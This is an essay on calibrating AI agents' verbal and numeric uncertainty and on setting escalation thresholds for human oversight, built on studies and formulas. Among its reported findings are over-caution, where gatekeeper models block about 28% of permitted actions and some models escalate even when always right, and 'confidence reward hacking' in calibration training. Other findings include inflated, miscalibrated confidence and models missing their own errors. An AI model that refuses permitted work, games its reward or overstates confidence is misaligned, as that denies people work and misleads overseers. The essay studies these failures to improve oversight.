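"Possible" is the vaguest of the common terms. Ulmer and colleagues' figures of 17% to 89% describe differences between people, but one person's meaning can also be very broad. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (Dhami and Mandel, 2022) cites a study in which "possible" covered 63 percentage points for some physicians. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey Wark published alongside Kent's essay, found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement about other terms.

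Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, without modifiers such as "barely" or "distinctly". Others have used the word as an estimate. The photo interpreters of Kent's day used it for what he would have called "probable", and a more recent proposal in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, sets it at 30% to 50%. An agent's vocabulary should probably leave the word out and use a plainer code, such as NO ESTIMATE, for the events Kent had in mind. Kent also warned that readers who see too many trivial "possibles" will stop noticing the important ones, and changing the term won't prevent that.

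People differ more in how they interpret negative terms than positive ones. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, the standard deviation of best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" and about 13 for "likely" and "very likely". This may be because "likely" makes people think of reasons the event would happen, while "unlikely" makes them think of its absence, which gives them nothing definite to picture.

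Because of this difference in focus, a phrase can also work as advice. Wintle and colleagues describe a study of a medical treatment in which people gave "some possibility" and "quite uncertain" the same numerical probability, but almost three times as many endorsed the treatment when they read that there was "some possibility" it would work as when they read that this was "quite uncertain". Kent had noticed that an analyst who sees a 30% chance of something serious can correctly call it "improbable" according to his table, but that the word makes the danger sound smaller than the analyst intends.

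Suppose the migration agent thinks there is a 25% chance that a merge will erase a customer's payment history. "The merge is unlikely to erase the history" sounds like a reason to go ahead, while "there is some chance the merge will erase the history" sounds like a reason to make a copy first. The overseer's decision should not depend on which phrase the model happened to produce. Numbers don't remove this problem entirely, since a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving both figures.

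Writers tend to like words because they come more easily than numbers and are harder to prove wrong. Mandel and Irwin cite a study of US National Weather Service tweets in which 99.9% of the probabilistic forecasts used verbal terms. Readers tend to want numbers, especially when the decision matters. In a human organisation these preferences conflict, because somebody has to do the extra work, but a designer can simply require an AI agent to give a number. If the agent has anything like a wish for an easier or safer sentence, that wish shouldn't count for much against the needs of the person who has to decide.

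### Rare but serious risks

Most official scales make their finest distinctions between probabilities that an overseer may least need to tell apart. NATO's "highly unlikely", for example, covers everything below 10%. If an agent is about to process 100,000 accounts, that term applies both to a 9% chance of corrupting each one, which would damage about 9,000 accounts on average, and to a 0.001% chance, which would damage one.

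Surgeons face this problem daily. Harris, Tran and colleagues (2022) looked for better words to solve it in *An Appropriate Verbal Probability Lexicon for Communicating Surgical Risks Is Unlikely to Exist*. They asked 49 ear, nose and throat surgeons which expressions they used with patients. The surgeons gave 84 expressions, 56 of which came from only one surgeon each. Surgeons and members of the public then assigned numbers to the ten most common expressions. Members of the public gave higher numbers than surgeons did and disagreed more with one another.

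Finally, Harris and colleagues asked members of the public to supply words for ten probabilities that matter in surgery, most of them low. People typically couldn't find a different expression for each one. The team had planned to test the resulting vocabulary in a fourth study, but couldn't because the responses didn't produce one. They concluded that surgeons should use numbers for low risks.

Special scales for rare events exist, but they can conflict with general ones. The European Union's scale for the side effects of medicines runs from "very rare" (up to 1 in 10,000) to "very common" (more than 1 in 10). A 9% risk is therefore "common" on a medicine leaflet and "very unlikely" in an IPCC report. Harris and colleagues also cite a survey about complications after surgery, in which the middle half of medical professionals' answers for a "high" risk ranged from 10% to 40%. People adjust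 what these words mean to suit the subject and how bad the outcome would be, so an agent that handles both newsletters and payments can't rely on "high risk" to mean the same thing in both.

### How likely, and how good is the evidence?

A bare probability doesn't show why an agent is in doubt or how much evidence it has considered. The agent might put the chance that the daughter owns an account at 50% after reading every document on file, or before opening the archive.

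The IPCC deals with the problem by using separate scales. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among its sources as low, medium or high. They may then use these ratings to assign a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", which readers are not meant to treat as a probability. Mastrandrea and colleagues also forbid authors to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

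ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers can confuse the two. A reader of "we have moderate confidence that an attack is likely" could take "moderate confidence" as a comment on the evidence or as a further reduction in the odds. Similarly, Kent showed that if "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it is likely" should mean about 56%, which no one who writes it intends.

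Confidence levels need to be explained as well as stated separately. The 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which was badly wrong, gave confidence levels without explaining them, according to a research note from National Intelligence University. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of how well agencies express uncertainty, and since 2007 analysts have had to give the basis for their confidence.

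Calling this second field "evidence" would be safer in AI reports, because developers already use "confidence" for a model's estimate of how likely it is to be right, as MARC does, while the IPCC uses the word for nearly the opposite purpose.

### Do numbers suggest false precision?

People who favour words over numbers often argue that a number makes a guess look like a measurement. If an agent has read two contradictory records and writes "70%", the overseer may wrongly assume that the agent calculated the figure, whereas "likely" sounds like a judgement.

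This is a good argument against an unexplained "70%", but a weaker one against numbers in general, because a range can be as wide as the evidence requires. Readers can see how rough an estimate "between 40% and 90%" is, but they have to guess how rough "likely" is, and their guesses differ. Budescu and colleagues suspect that readers' disagreement over the IPCC's terms often exceeds the disagreement among the scientists who chose them. Their experiment also showed that readers notice the width of a range, since those who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ones in return.

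Wintle and colleagues describe an eight-year trial in a Canadian intelligence unit, in which analysts added figures such as "1/10" to their verbal forecasts. Many resisted at first because they feared the numbers would look scientific. According to the official who ran the trial, the analysts got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their judgements.

Ranges also have problems. Mandel and Irwin note that "likely (60% to 90%)" could be either a definition of the word or the analyst's estimate for this particular event. An analyst who is sure the chance is close to 85% would have to print the same range as one who has only a vague idea. Mandel and Irwin would drop the word so that the range can describe the estimate. Budescu would keep the word but let authors narrow the range, such as to "likely (65% to 75%)". Readers may also draw different conclusions from the same range, partly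 because of what they already believe, but giving a best estimate alongside the limits reduces this.

The main reason to add a word to the number is convenience. A word is easier to say in a meeting and may suit people who dislike figures. Mandel and Irwin found no harm in adding one, but they cite a study of a cancer medicine in which people overestimated side effects far more when they saw a word and a number than when they saw the number alone. On this evidence, an agent should always give the number and may add a word.

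### A sample scale for an agent

The scale below borrows its middle bands from ICD 203, assigns each boundary to one side and uses no words at the extremes.

| Chance that the claim is true | Optional term | How to write it |
|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | none | Expected errors, such as "wrong in about 3 of 1,000 cases" |
| Above 80%, up to 95% | Very likely | Best estimate and range |
| Above 55%, up to 80% | Likely | Best estimate and range |
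| From 45% to 55% | Roughly even | Best estimate and range |
| From 20% to below 45% | Unlikely | Best estimate and range |
| From 5% to below 20% | Very unlikely | Best estimate and range |
| Below 5% | none | Expected cases, such as "about 3 in 1,000" |
| No useful range | NO ESTIMATE | The reason |

Two entries from the records migration might look like this:

```
CLAIM:       the daughter owns this account
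LIKELIHOOD:  70%, range 60-80% (likely)
EVIDENCE:    limited; both systems checked, contract not found

CLAIM:       a merge will erase a customer's payment history
LIKELIHOOD:  about 3 in 1,000 merges
EVIDENCE:    medium; 3 losses in 1,000 trial merges
```

The range in the first entry is the agent's estimate for this account, not the definition of "likely". Ordinary code should choose the term from the best estimate, since a language model may use "likely" for different probabilities than the published scale does. The claim also has to be specific, because a 70% chance of "problems with the account" is still ambiguous.

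Wintle and colleagues tested four of these five terms with nearly the same bands, but nobody has tested this combination on overseers. The bands' limits are somewhat arbitrary. A team that works mainly with rare failures might do better with no terms at all, and the second entry would lose nothing without one.

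## Checking that a model's terms match its accuracy

A published scale can fail in two ways when a language model uses it. The model may use a word differently from how its readers understand it, for example by writing "likely" when its estimate is 95%. Or it may use the word as the scale defines it but still be wrong too often, so that claims it rates at 90% prove true only 60% of the time. Asking the model what its words mean can reveal the first fault, but detecting the second requires a record of its claims and their outcomes.

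### What models take the words to mean

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on 11 expressions, ten times each. The models ranged from the small Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers compared the results with human averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 earlier studies. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people did and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37.

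Part of that gap may come from the choice of human data. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined a different set of studies and got a human value of 46 for "possible", which is much closer to the models' values.

The models also tended to give higher numbers than people for the other expressions between the fixed points, so a reader who sees "side effects are unlikely" will tend to imagine a smaller risk than the model meant. There was weak evidence that this gap is about two points wider for negative words than for positive ones.

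The models may differ from people partly because they treat opposite terms more consistently. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, the percentages assigned to them would add up to 100. The models' percentages added up to about 96, and people's to only 85.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model converted consistently between numbers and words. They gave it a number and asked for a matching word, then gave it that word in a separate query and asked for a number. If a model turns 72 into "likely" and then "likely" into 75, its error is 3 points. They repeated this 150 times for each model.

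| Model | Average round-trip error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25. Four models did worse than that, including the last two in the table. Even a perfectly consistent model would have some error, because there are fewer words than numbers. A low error also doesn't show that readers will understand the model, because one that consistently used "likely" to mean a 20% chance would do very well.

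Newer models do not always interpret uncertainty terms more like people do. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared two older models with a survey of 123 people. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of 17 expressions, and GPT-4 on 12. The probability GPT-4 assigned to "we doubt" also differed by 40 points between English and Chinese prompts.

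An agent usually has an estimate and needs to choose a word for it from a closed list, which is the reverse of these word-to-number tests. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated forecasts, each made up of 100 sampled probabilities, and had them choose from the IPCC's seven likelihood terms. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on whether higher probabilities got stronger words, with a penalty for terms it never used. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and chose the same word every time it saw the same forecast. Two Qwen3 models scored 0.78 and 0.70, and the other six scored lower.

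The weaker models scored no better when they were given the central probability and didn't have to work it out from 100 numbers, so their difficulty seems to lie in choosing the word. A lookup table does that step without error, so even GPT-5.4 could at best equal it.

The same models were much worse at describing how firm a forecast was. They mostly used "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", and GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37, or 0.57 when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured firmness differently. This is a reason to have an agent use the evidence field to list what it checked, as well as to rate the evidence "limited" or "medium".

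### How VOCAL fits values to a model's record

If a model reliably uses "almost certain" for answers that prove right two-thirds of the time, the phrase is still informative to someone who knows that rate. VOCAL, a method that Duan and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, is meant to learn from a model's results how its phrases correspond to its accuracy.

1. The researchers built a table of 115 expressions with the average value people give each. "Almost certain" is 0.92, "very likely" 0.853 and "likely" 0.655.
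2. They asked each model questions with known answers, and told it to include expressions of uncertainty in its reply and list the ones it used.
3. They gave each reply a score by averaging the values of its expressions.
4. They then adjusted the values so that the scores matched the model's results on 300 questions from each dataset as closely as possible.
5. They tested the new values on 1,000 other questions from each dataset.

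The fourth step minimises a standard penalty for wrong probabilities:

$$-z\log c_y-(1-z)\log(1-c_y)$$

Here $c_y$ is the reply's score, and $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a model used a phrase on its own in 40 replies and 30 were right, the value with the smallest penalty would be 30/40, or 0.75. The method mostly extends this calculation to replies that contain several phrases.

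Duan and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With the human values, GPT-4o scored 0.41 on a set of school maths problems, so its wrong answers tended to be worded slightly more confidently than its right ones. The fitted values raised this to about 0.6. VOCAL also beat two methods based on the probability of the model's output in five of six comparisons, and often came close to methods that involve asking the model the same question several times.

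A good AUROC shows only that the scores rank answers well. GPT-4o's fitted scores still differed from its actual accuracy by 13 percentage points on average across three datasets. A further correction against known outcomes reduced the gap to about 3 points.

Some of the values look doubtful. For GPT-4o on science questions, the fitted value of "very likely" was 0.355 and that of "likely" was exactly 0. It seems more plausible that the model rarely used "likely" in the training questions, and happened to be wrong when it did, than that it is always wrong when it uses the word. Three other expressions shared the value 0.839, which also suggests there was too little data to tell them apart.

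VOCAL handles rare phrases by moving the values of similar phrases closer together. But it measures similarity by shared three-part sequences, presumably of letters, so "likely" and "unlikely" count as similar. A fixed vocabulary of five terms would avoid most of this problem, because each term would appear often enough for its accuracy to be measured separately.

The models are also old. Duan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1, two versions of Qwen2.5 and two small Llama models. DeepSeek-V3.1, the newest, came out in August 2025, and most of the others date from 2024 or earlier. Their age makes the fitted values unsuitable for current agents, though the procedure would work with any model that has a record of outcomes.

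### Whether models notice their own mistakes

Assigning values to words can help only if the model's wording changes when it is more likely to be wrong. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested this by having four models solve maths problems step by step and state their confidence after every step. Claude Opus 5.5, which could see the correct solution but not the confidence figures, then found the first wrong step in each of 2,017 flawed attempts.

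At that step, the models' average confidence in what they had just written was between 95.3% and 99.9%. Confidence that the solution was still on track fell by 10 points or more in 8.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors and in at most 1.6% of the other models' errors. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, the AUROC for telling wrong steps from right ones was between 0.50 and 0.56, barely better than guessing.

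The models did respond to doubt from outside. When Theron replaced their stated confidence at the wrong step with 10% and let them continue, they reached the right answer 4 to 23 percentage points more often than when the figure was 95%. But false alarms also did harm, because models abandoned sound work. For Llama, a low figure raised accuracy by 10.2 points after a wrong step and lowered it by 13.0 points after a right one. To help Llama overall, an outside monitor would therefore need to be right in more than 56% of its warnings, since 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0) is 0.56.

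All four models are small, date from 2024, and lack the reinforcement learning that teaches newer models to reason at length, so current agents may well notice more of their own errors. Still, an overseer shouldn't take a run of steps marked "99%" as evidence that someone has checked them.

### Three ways to produce the term

A model can choose its own likelihood term, state a number that software turns into a term, or leave software to work out the number from other signals.

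| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model picks the word | A prompt with the list | A wrong word and a wrong estimate look the same |
| The model gives a number and software picks the word | A lookup table | Stated numbers are often too high and bunch together |
| Software derives the number from repeated samples | Several runs of each task | Higher cost, and all the runs can share one mistake |
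| Software derives the number from internal signals | Access to the model's output probabilities, and usually training | Not available for every model |

Letting the model pick the word is the easiest approach, and it can work. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that most models' expressions of doubt are poorly calibrated by default, but that a model with extra training on them did better than both stated numbers and repeated sampling on one set of questions. But if too many "very likely" claims prove false, the company can't tell whether the model overestimated the probability or estimated it correctly and picked the wrong word.

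When a model states its confidence as a number and a lookup table converts that number to a term, only the model's estimate can be wrong. However, models tend to reuse a few numbers. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B on maths and coding problems and recorded the confidence they stated. On the coding problems, one version gave its highest figure to half of its answers, even though the researchers had trained it specifically to give calibrated numbers. A team with time to check all but the safest 20% of answers couldn't use that figure to identify which ones to skip.

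Repeated sampling estimates a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked five models each question 20 times, grouped the answers by meaning and took the share in the largest group as the raw score. If the records agent names the daughter as the owner in 17 of 20 runs, its raw score is 85%. Software then corrected each score using questions with known answers, looked up phrases matching the corrected score, and had a model rewrite the answer with those phrases.

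This reduced the gap between the confidence the wording conveyed and the answers' actual accuracy by 45% to 59%, depending on the dataset. Starting from the model's original wording instead of repeated samples reduced the gap by 38% to 43%. Yeh and colleagues also gave the rewriting model the corrected score and let it choose the phrase, but this worked less well than looking the phrase up. Three small language models served as the readers, so the experiment doesn't show how people would interpret the rewritten answers.

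Agreement between runs can be misleading, because all 20 may name the wrong owner if they use the same outdated contract. Twenty runs also cost roughly twenty times as much as one, which may be reasonable for a disputed account but not for 10,000 routine merges.

Fan and colleagues avoided both the favourite numbers and the repeated runs by reading confidence from inside the model. Their method, CREDO, reserves two special symbols, H and L, and looks at the probability that the model would write each one next:

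$$c=\frac{P(H)}{P(H)+P(L)}$$

If the model gives H a probability of 0.6 and L a probability of 0.2, its confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The symbols mean nothing at first, so the researchers train the model until this ratio matches how often its answers are right. The ratio can take any value between 0 and 1. On maths problems, CREDO gave 372 usable cut-offs, compared with 15 to 22 for the trained models that stated a number. Among the half of the maths answers with the highest confidence, 98.6% were right with CREDO and at most 95.8% with the others.

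For most companies, a stated number with a lookup table is probably the best place to start. It works with any model, and the numbers are easy to correct once there are outcomes to compare them with.

### Checking 200 "very likely" reports

Suppose the records agent has marked 200 guesses about account owners as "very likely", which its scale defines as 80% to 95%. Staff contact all 200 customers and find that 142 guesses were right, or 71%. Luck could account for some of the shortfall, so the team calculates a 95% interval:

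$$0.71\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.71\times0.29}{200}}\approx0.71\pm0.06$$

The interval runs from about 65% to 77%, entirely below 80%, so the term fails the check. If the agent's real success rate were 80%, it would get about 160 right on average, and a result of 142 or lower would occur less than 1% of the time.

A smaller sample might have been inconclusive. With 36 right out of 50, the rate would be 72%, but the interval would run from about 60% to 84%. That overlaps the official band, so the team would need a larger sample.

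Staff should check every report or a random sample. The agent will look less accurate than it is if they call only the customers who complain, and more accurate if they skip the accounts that are hard to settle. The formula also assumes that the guesses are independent. If 40 of the 58 errors came from one mislabelled column, the 200 reports contain less information than 200 independent ones would, and the real interval is wider. In that case the team should fix the column before changing the scale.

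A term can also pass the check because high accuracy on some cases offsets low accuracy on others. Suppose 100 of the accounts belong to single customers and the agent gets 99 right, while the other 100 are joint accounts and it gets 71 right. The overall rate is 85%, well inside the band, but "very likely" greatly overstates the agent's accuracy on joint accounts. Teams should therefore break the results down by the types of case that overseers treat differently.

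### Redefining, remapping or retraining

The team could redefine "very likely" to mean 65% to 77%. This is quick but nearly always a mistake. The new band lies inside the one for "likely", overseers have already learned the old definition, and other agents may still use it. The change also moves the term further from ordinary usage, since people put "very likely" at about 85% in the table by Duan and colleagues.

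Remapping corrects the agent's estimates before the overseer sees them, without changing the scale. The measured interval fits within the band for "likely" (above 55%, up to 80%), so software could replace "very likely" with "likely" and print "71%, range 65–77%". *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) describes a similar correction for radiologists' phrases. It isn't clear whether doctors would accept the suggestions or could adjust their habits, but an agent's software can apply the correction every time.

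If the agent gives numbers, a curve can correct all of them together. Yeh and colleagues used a common one called Platt scaling:

$$p'=\sigma\big(w\cdot\operatorname{logit}(p)+b\big)$$

Here $p$ is the original estimate and $p'$ the corrected one. The logit function converts a probability into the logarithm of its odds, $\sigma$ converts the result back into a probability, and past outcomes determine $w$ and $b$. With $w=1$ and $b=-1$, a stated 87% becomes 71%, and a stated 95% becomes 87%. Yeh and colleagues fitted the curve on 30% of each dataset and tested it on the rest, which guards against a curve that works only on the data used to fit it.

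Remapping can't separate the 142 right guesses from the 58 wrong ones, so the corrected reports may be calibrated without showing the overseer which customers to call.

Retraining might help with that, because it can change how the model judges its own answers. Ordinary training on problems with checkable answers gives a reward only for being right. As *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out, this encourages a model to guess when it is unsure. A method called RLCR, from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), adds a penalty for misplaced confidence:

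$$r=a-(q-a)^2$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. If the real chance of being right is $p$, the average reward is $p^2-(q-p)^2$. The model does best by stating $q=p$, and it also gains by answering correctly more often, which raises $p$. A model with a 71% chance of being right gets an average reward of about 0.50 if it states 71% and 0.48 if it states 87%.

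The reward must give correct answers enough weight relative to calibration. Suppose a right answer counts for only a fifth as much, so the reward is $0.2a-(q-a)^2$. A model that has a 71% chance of being right and states 71% confidence would now earn about −0.06 on average. It could earn 0 by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this "confidence reward hacking", shows that it can happen on practical datasets and sets out conditions that prevent it.

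Training has had encouraging but uneven effects on the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, the average gap on coding problems was 18 percentage points with ordinary training and 8 with RLCR, but RLCR also lowered the share of right answers from 58% to 55%. On maths, the gap fell only from 20 to 16 points. Researchers are still revising the method. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning as well as the figure it gives at the end.

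A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't train it this way. It should remap the estimates now, tell overseers about the change, and send the results of the failed check to the provider. Until the correction is in place, some cases the agent labels "very likely" will go through without the human review they needed.

### Repeating the check for each model and task

A correction that works for questions about account owners may fail for questions about payment histories. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025), Liu, Zong and colleagues recorded how often seven models were right when they used each expression of confidence, across seven sets of questions. When they used those rates to predict accuracy, the average error was 8 percentage points on new questions from the same set and 18 on questions from a different set.

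The phrases' ranking by accuracy also changed between subjects, so a phrase that went with a model's best answers in one subject could go with mediocre ones in another. The accuracy of answers given with a particular phrase tended to rise and fall with the model's overall accuracy in the subject, which suggests that the phrases were less informative about individual answers than a reader would suppose. Stronger models were more consistent, but Liu and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-4o and Qwen2.5.

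Training doesn't remove the problem. RLCR's 8-point gap on coding problems came from a model trained on coding. When Fan and colleagues gave the same problems to a model trained with RLCR on maths, the gap was 23 points.

A new model version needs another check even if the task stays the same. An upgrade could raise the agent's accuracy on "very likely" claims from 71% to 90%, and the old correction would then make those claims sound far too doubtful. Changes to the prompt or the agent's tools can have similar effects. Every report should record the model version, the task and the original number so the team can separate old results from new ones.

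The team can check a new version without waiting for 200 new outcomes by running it on a set of settled cases before switching over. The team must give the agent the records as they were before staff settled each dispute, because the corrected database contains the answer. Old cases may also be easier or harder than current ones, so the team should then check a random sample of live reports. Until enough outcomes are in, the report can mark its estimates "unchecked for this version".

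## Deciding which reports should stop the work

Suppose the records agent passes the calibration check, so about 80% of the guesses it rates at 80% prove right. The team still has to decide whether 80% is good enough for a merge. Asking a colleague takes up their time even if the guess was right, while a wrong merge does more harm but happens only some of the time. The cut-off depends on how the lost time compares with the harm from wrong merges, given how often they happen.

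### The escalation threshold

Let a human decision cost $c$ and an uncorrected error cost $R$ times as much, or $Rc$. An agent with a probability $p$ of being right is wrong with probability $1-p$, so acting costs $(1-p)Rc$ on average. Escalating costs $c$. The agent should therefore escalate when

$$(1-p)Rc>c,\quad\text{which means}\quad p<1-\frac{1}{R}$$

The confidence threshold is 75% if an error is four times as bad as having a human decide, and 95% if it is twenty times as bad.

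$R$ can change during a job. Suppose a colleague needs five minutes to decide who owns an account. Until tonight's backup, undoing a wrong merge takes twenty minutes, so $R$ is 4 and the agent can act on a guess that is 80% likely to be right. After the backup, staff would have to rebuild the record from letters and phone calls. If that takes 100 minutes, $R$ is 20 and the agent should ask, even though its guess is no less likely to be right.

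The formula assumes that the overseer is always right. If the overseer is wrong with probability $e$, escalating has an expected loss of $c+eRc$ and the threshold falls to $1-1/R-e$. With $R=4$ and an overseer who is wrong 5% of the time, the agent should ask when it is less than 70% confident. The loss from waiting is also part of $c$. If each pause holds up other work and doubles $c$, $R$ falls from 4 to 2, and the threshold with an overseer who is always right falls from 75% to 50%.

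An agent that treats each case separately may ask too rarely. If all 312 ownership conflicts have the same cause, the agent can settle them with one question, but a wrong assumption would affect every one. If a wrong assumption in a single case is four times as bad as asking a question ($R=4$), getting all of them wrong is 312 × 4 = 1,248 times as bad, so the agent should ask unless it is more than 99.9% sure.

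The threshold also works only if the agent's estimates are calibrated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that a constant bias shifts the threshold by the same amount. When $R=4$, an agent that overstates its chances by ten points escalates only when its true chance of success is below 65%. If its true chance is 66%, it acts, with an average loss of $1.36c$, compared with $c$ for asking a question.

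### The thresholds models use by default

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also measured how readily models escalate when nobody gives them a threshold. They tested eight models, two from each of four families, on tasks built from records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. They used a fifth task, on ethical dilemmas, as a side check.

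Each prompt included a hint about how predictable the case was, for example, that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 got their loans. The model made a prediction, then either implemented it or escalated. The researchers fitted a line to the escalation rates at different levels of accuracy. The model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which the line crosses a 50% escalation rate.

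| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right.

The prompts didn't give any costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself, but a company could easily get one it doesn't want. By the formula, a threshold of 91% corresponds to an $R$ of about 11, and 53% to an $R$ of about 2. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with the larger GPT-5-mini would therefore get an agent that acts as if mistakes were a fifth as costly.

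The researchers then removed the hints and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Averages could hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate was 80% overall, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates for particular conditions ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. With this method, anything else that made a model escalate less would also look like overconfidence.

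The next experiment involved telling two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, and letting them reason for longer. The table shows how often the models' choices matched the 75% rule.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The first and third rows are a harsh test because a model that doesn't know the costs can't apply the right threshold. But even with both kinds of help, Qwen made the wrong choice about one time in five and GPT-5-mini about one time in eight.

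These models are well behind the current ones, but newer models have their own defaults, which can change with the stakes. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured risk premiums, meaning how much expected value a model gives up to avoid a gamble. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 had premiums of about 5% at the lowest stakes and roughly 15% at $10 million. A company that tests an agent on small refunds therefore can't assume it will be equally cautious with large ones.

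### Applying the threshold in software

Training can teach a model the rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by $R$ and compare the result with 1. The model then made the right choice in every case except one, an exact tie. These cases included the film task, which they had left out of the training.

Without the hint, accuracy fell from 100% to about 84% on the two tasks tested. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used a made-up accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. At $R=4$, it made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught it to make a comparison that takes one line of code, but not to estimate the probability.

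It makes more sense to let ordinary code do the comparison. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a scoring rule that gives one point for a right answer, gives nothing for abstaining and deducts $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer. Under this rule, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, the same threshold as before with $R=1+\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is 100, the threshold is about 99%.

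The models hardly abstained more as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. When Wang and colleagues applied the threshold in code to the models' stated confidence, all ten scored better under high penalties on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. But they all still scored below zero, the score for never answering, because their stated confidence was so inflated that too many wrong answers cleared the threshold.

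Other evidence suggests that models do use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models it tested. Both findings can be true, because a model can abstain more often when it is less sure and still use the same confidence cut-off whether the penalty for a mistake is one point or a hundred.

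Agents also behave differently when doing a task than when judging a proposed action. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios, such as tidying a downloads folder. When judging a proposed action, the models were 17 to 63 percentage points less willing to go ahead if it was irreversible, depending on the model. But when they did the task themselves with tools, every model stopped to ask less often than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 4.2% of cases, down from 47.5%. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so it isn't clear what caused the drop.

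The three models that Pochampally tested did much better when a written policy settled whether to ask, and were right 97% to 100% of the time. The cases were simple, but the result is a good reason to give agents explicit rules instead of telling them to use their judgement.

Models can also stop work too often. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tested 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting as gatekeepers for workplace actions. The models blocked 28.1% of the actions they should have allowed and allowed 1.0% of those they should have blocked. All 30 combinations blocked a credit-limit increase that had already passed signed fairness checks. The error rates depend on whose judgement counts as correct, and were 41.1% and 0.36% when the answer key was the majority view of three human raters.

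Whether this is too cautious depends on $R$. Given 100 safe actions and 100 unsafe ones, the gatekeepers would make about 28 unnecessary requests and let one bad action through. The requests would outweigh the bad action unless $R$ was above about 29. In most offices safe actions greatly outnumber unsafe ones, so the unnecessary requests would weigh more heavily. The formula also leaves out how frequent requests wear down an overseer's attention.

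### What coarse bands cost

Many systems report only "low", "medium" or "high" and treat every case in a band alike. Suppose $R=4$ and the "medium" band holds 100 cases. The agent has a 65% chance of being right in 50 of them and an 80% chance in the other 50. If one human decision costs one unit:

- Escalating every case costs 100 units.
- Acting on every case costs 50 × 0.35 × 4 = 70 units for the first group and 50 × 0.20 × 4 = 40 for the second, or 110 in total.
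- Escalating the first group and acting on the second costs 50 + 40 = 90 units.

An overseer who sees only "medium" can't choose the third option, so the coarse label wastes at least 10 units.

The team could move the boundary to 75%, but that would help only with actions where $R$ is 4. The table adds a "high" band with 50 cases at 85% and 50 at 98%, and shows what happens when errors are more serious.

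| Band | $R$ | Escalate all | Act on all | Split at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
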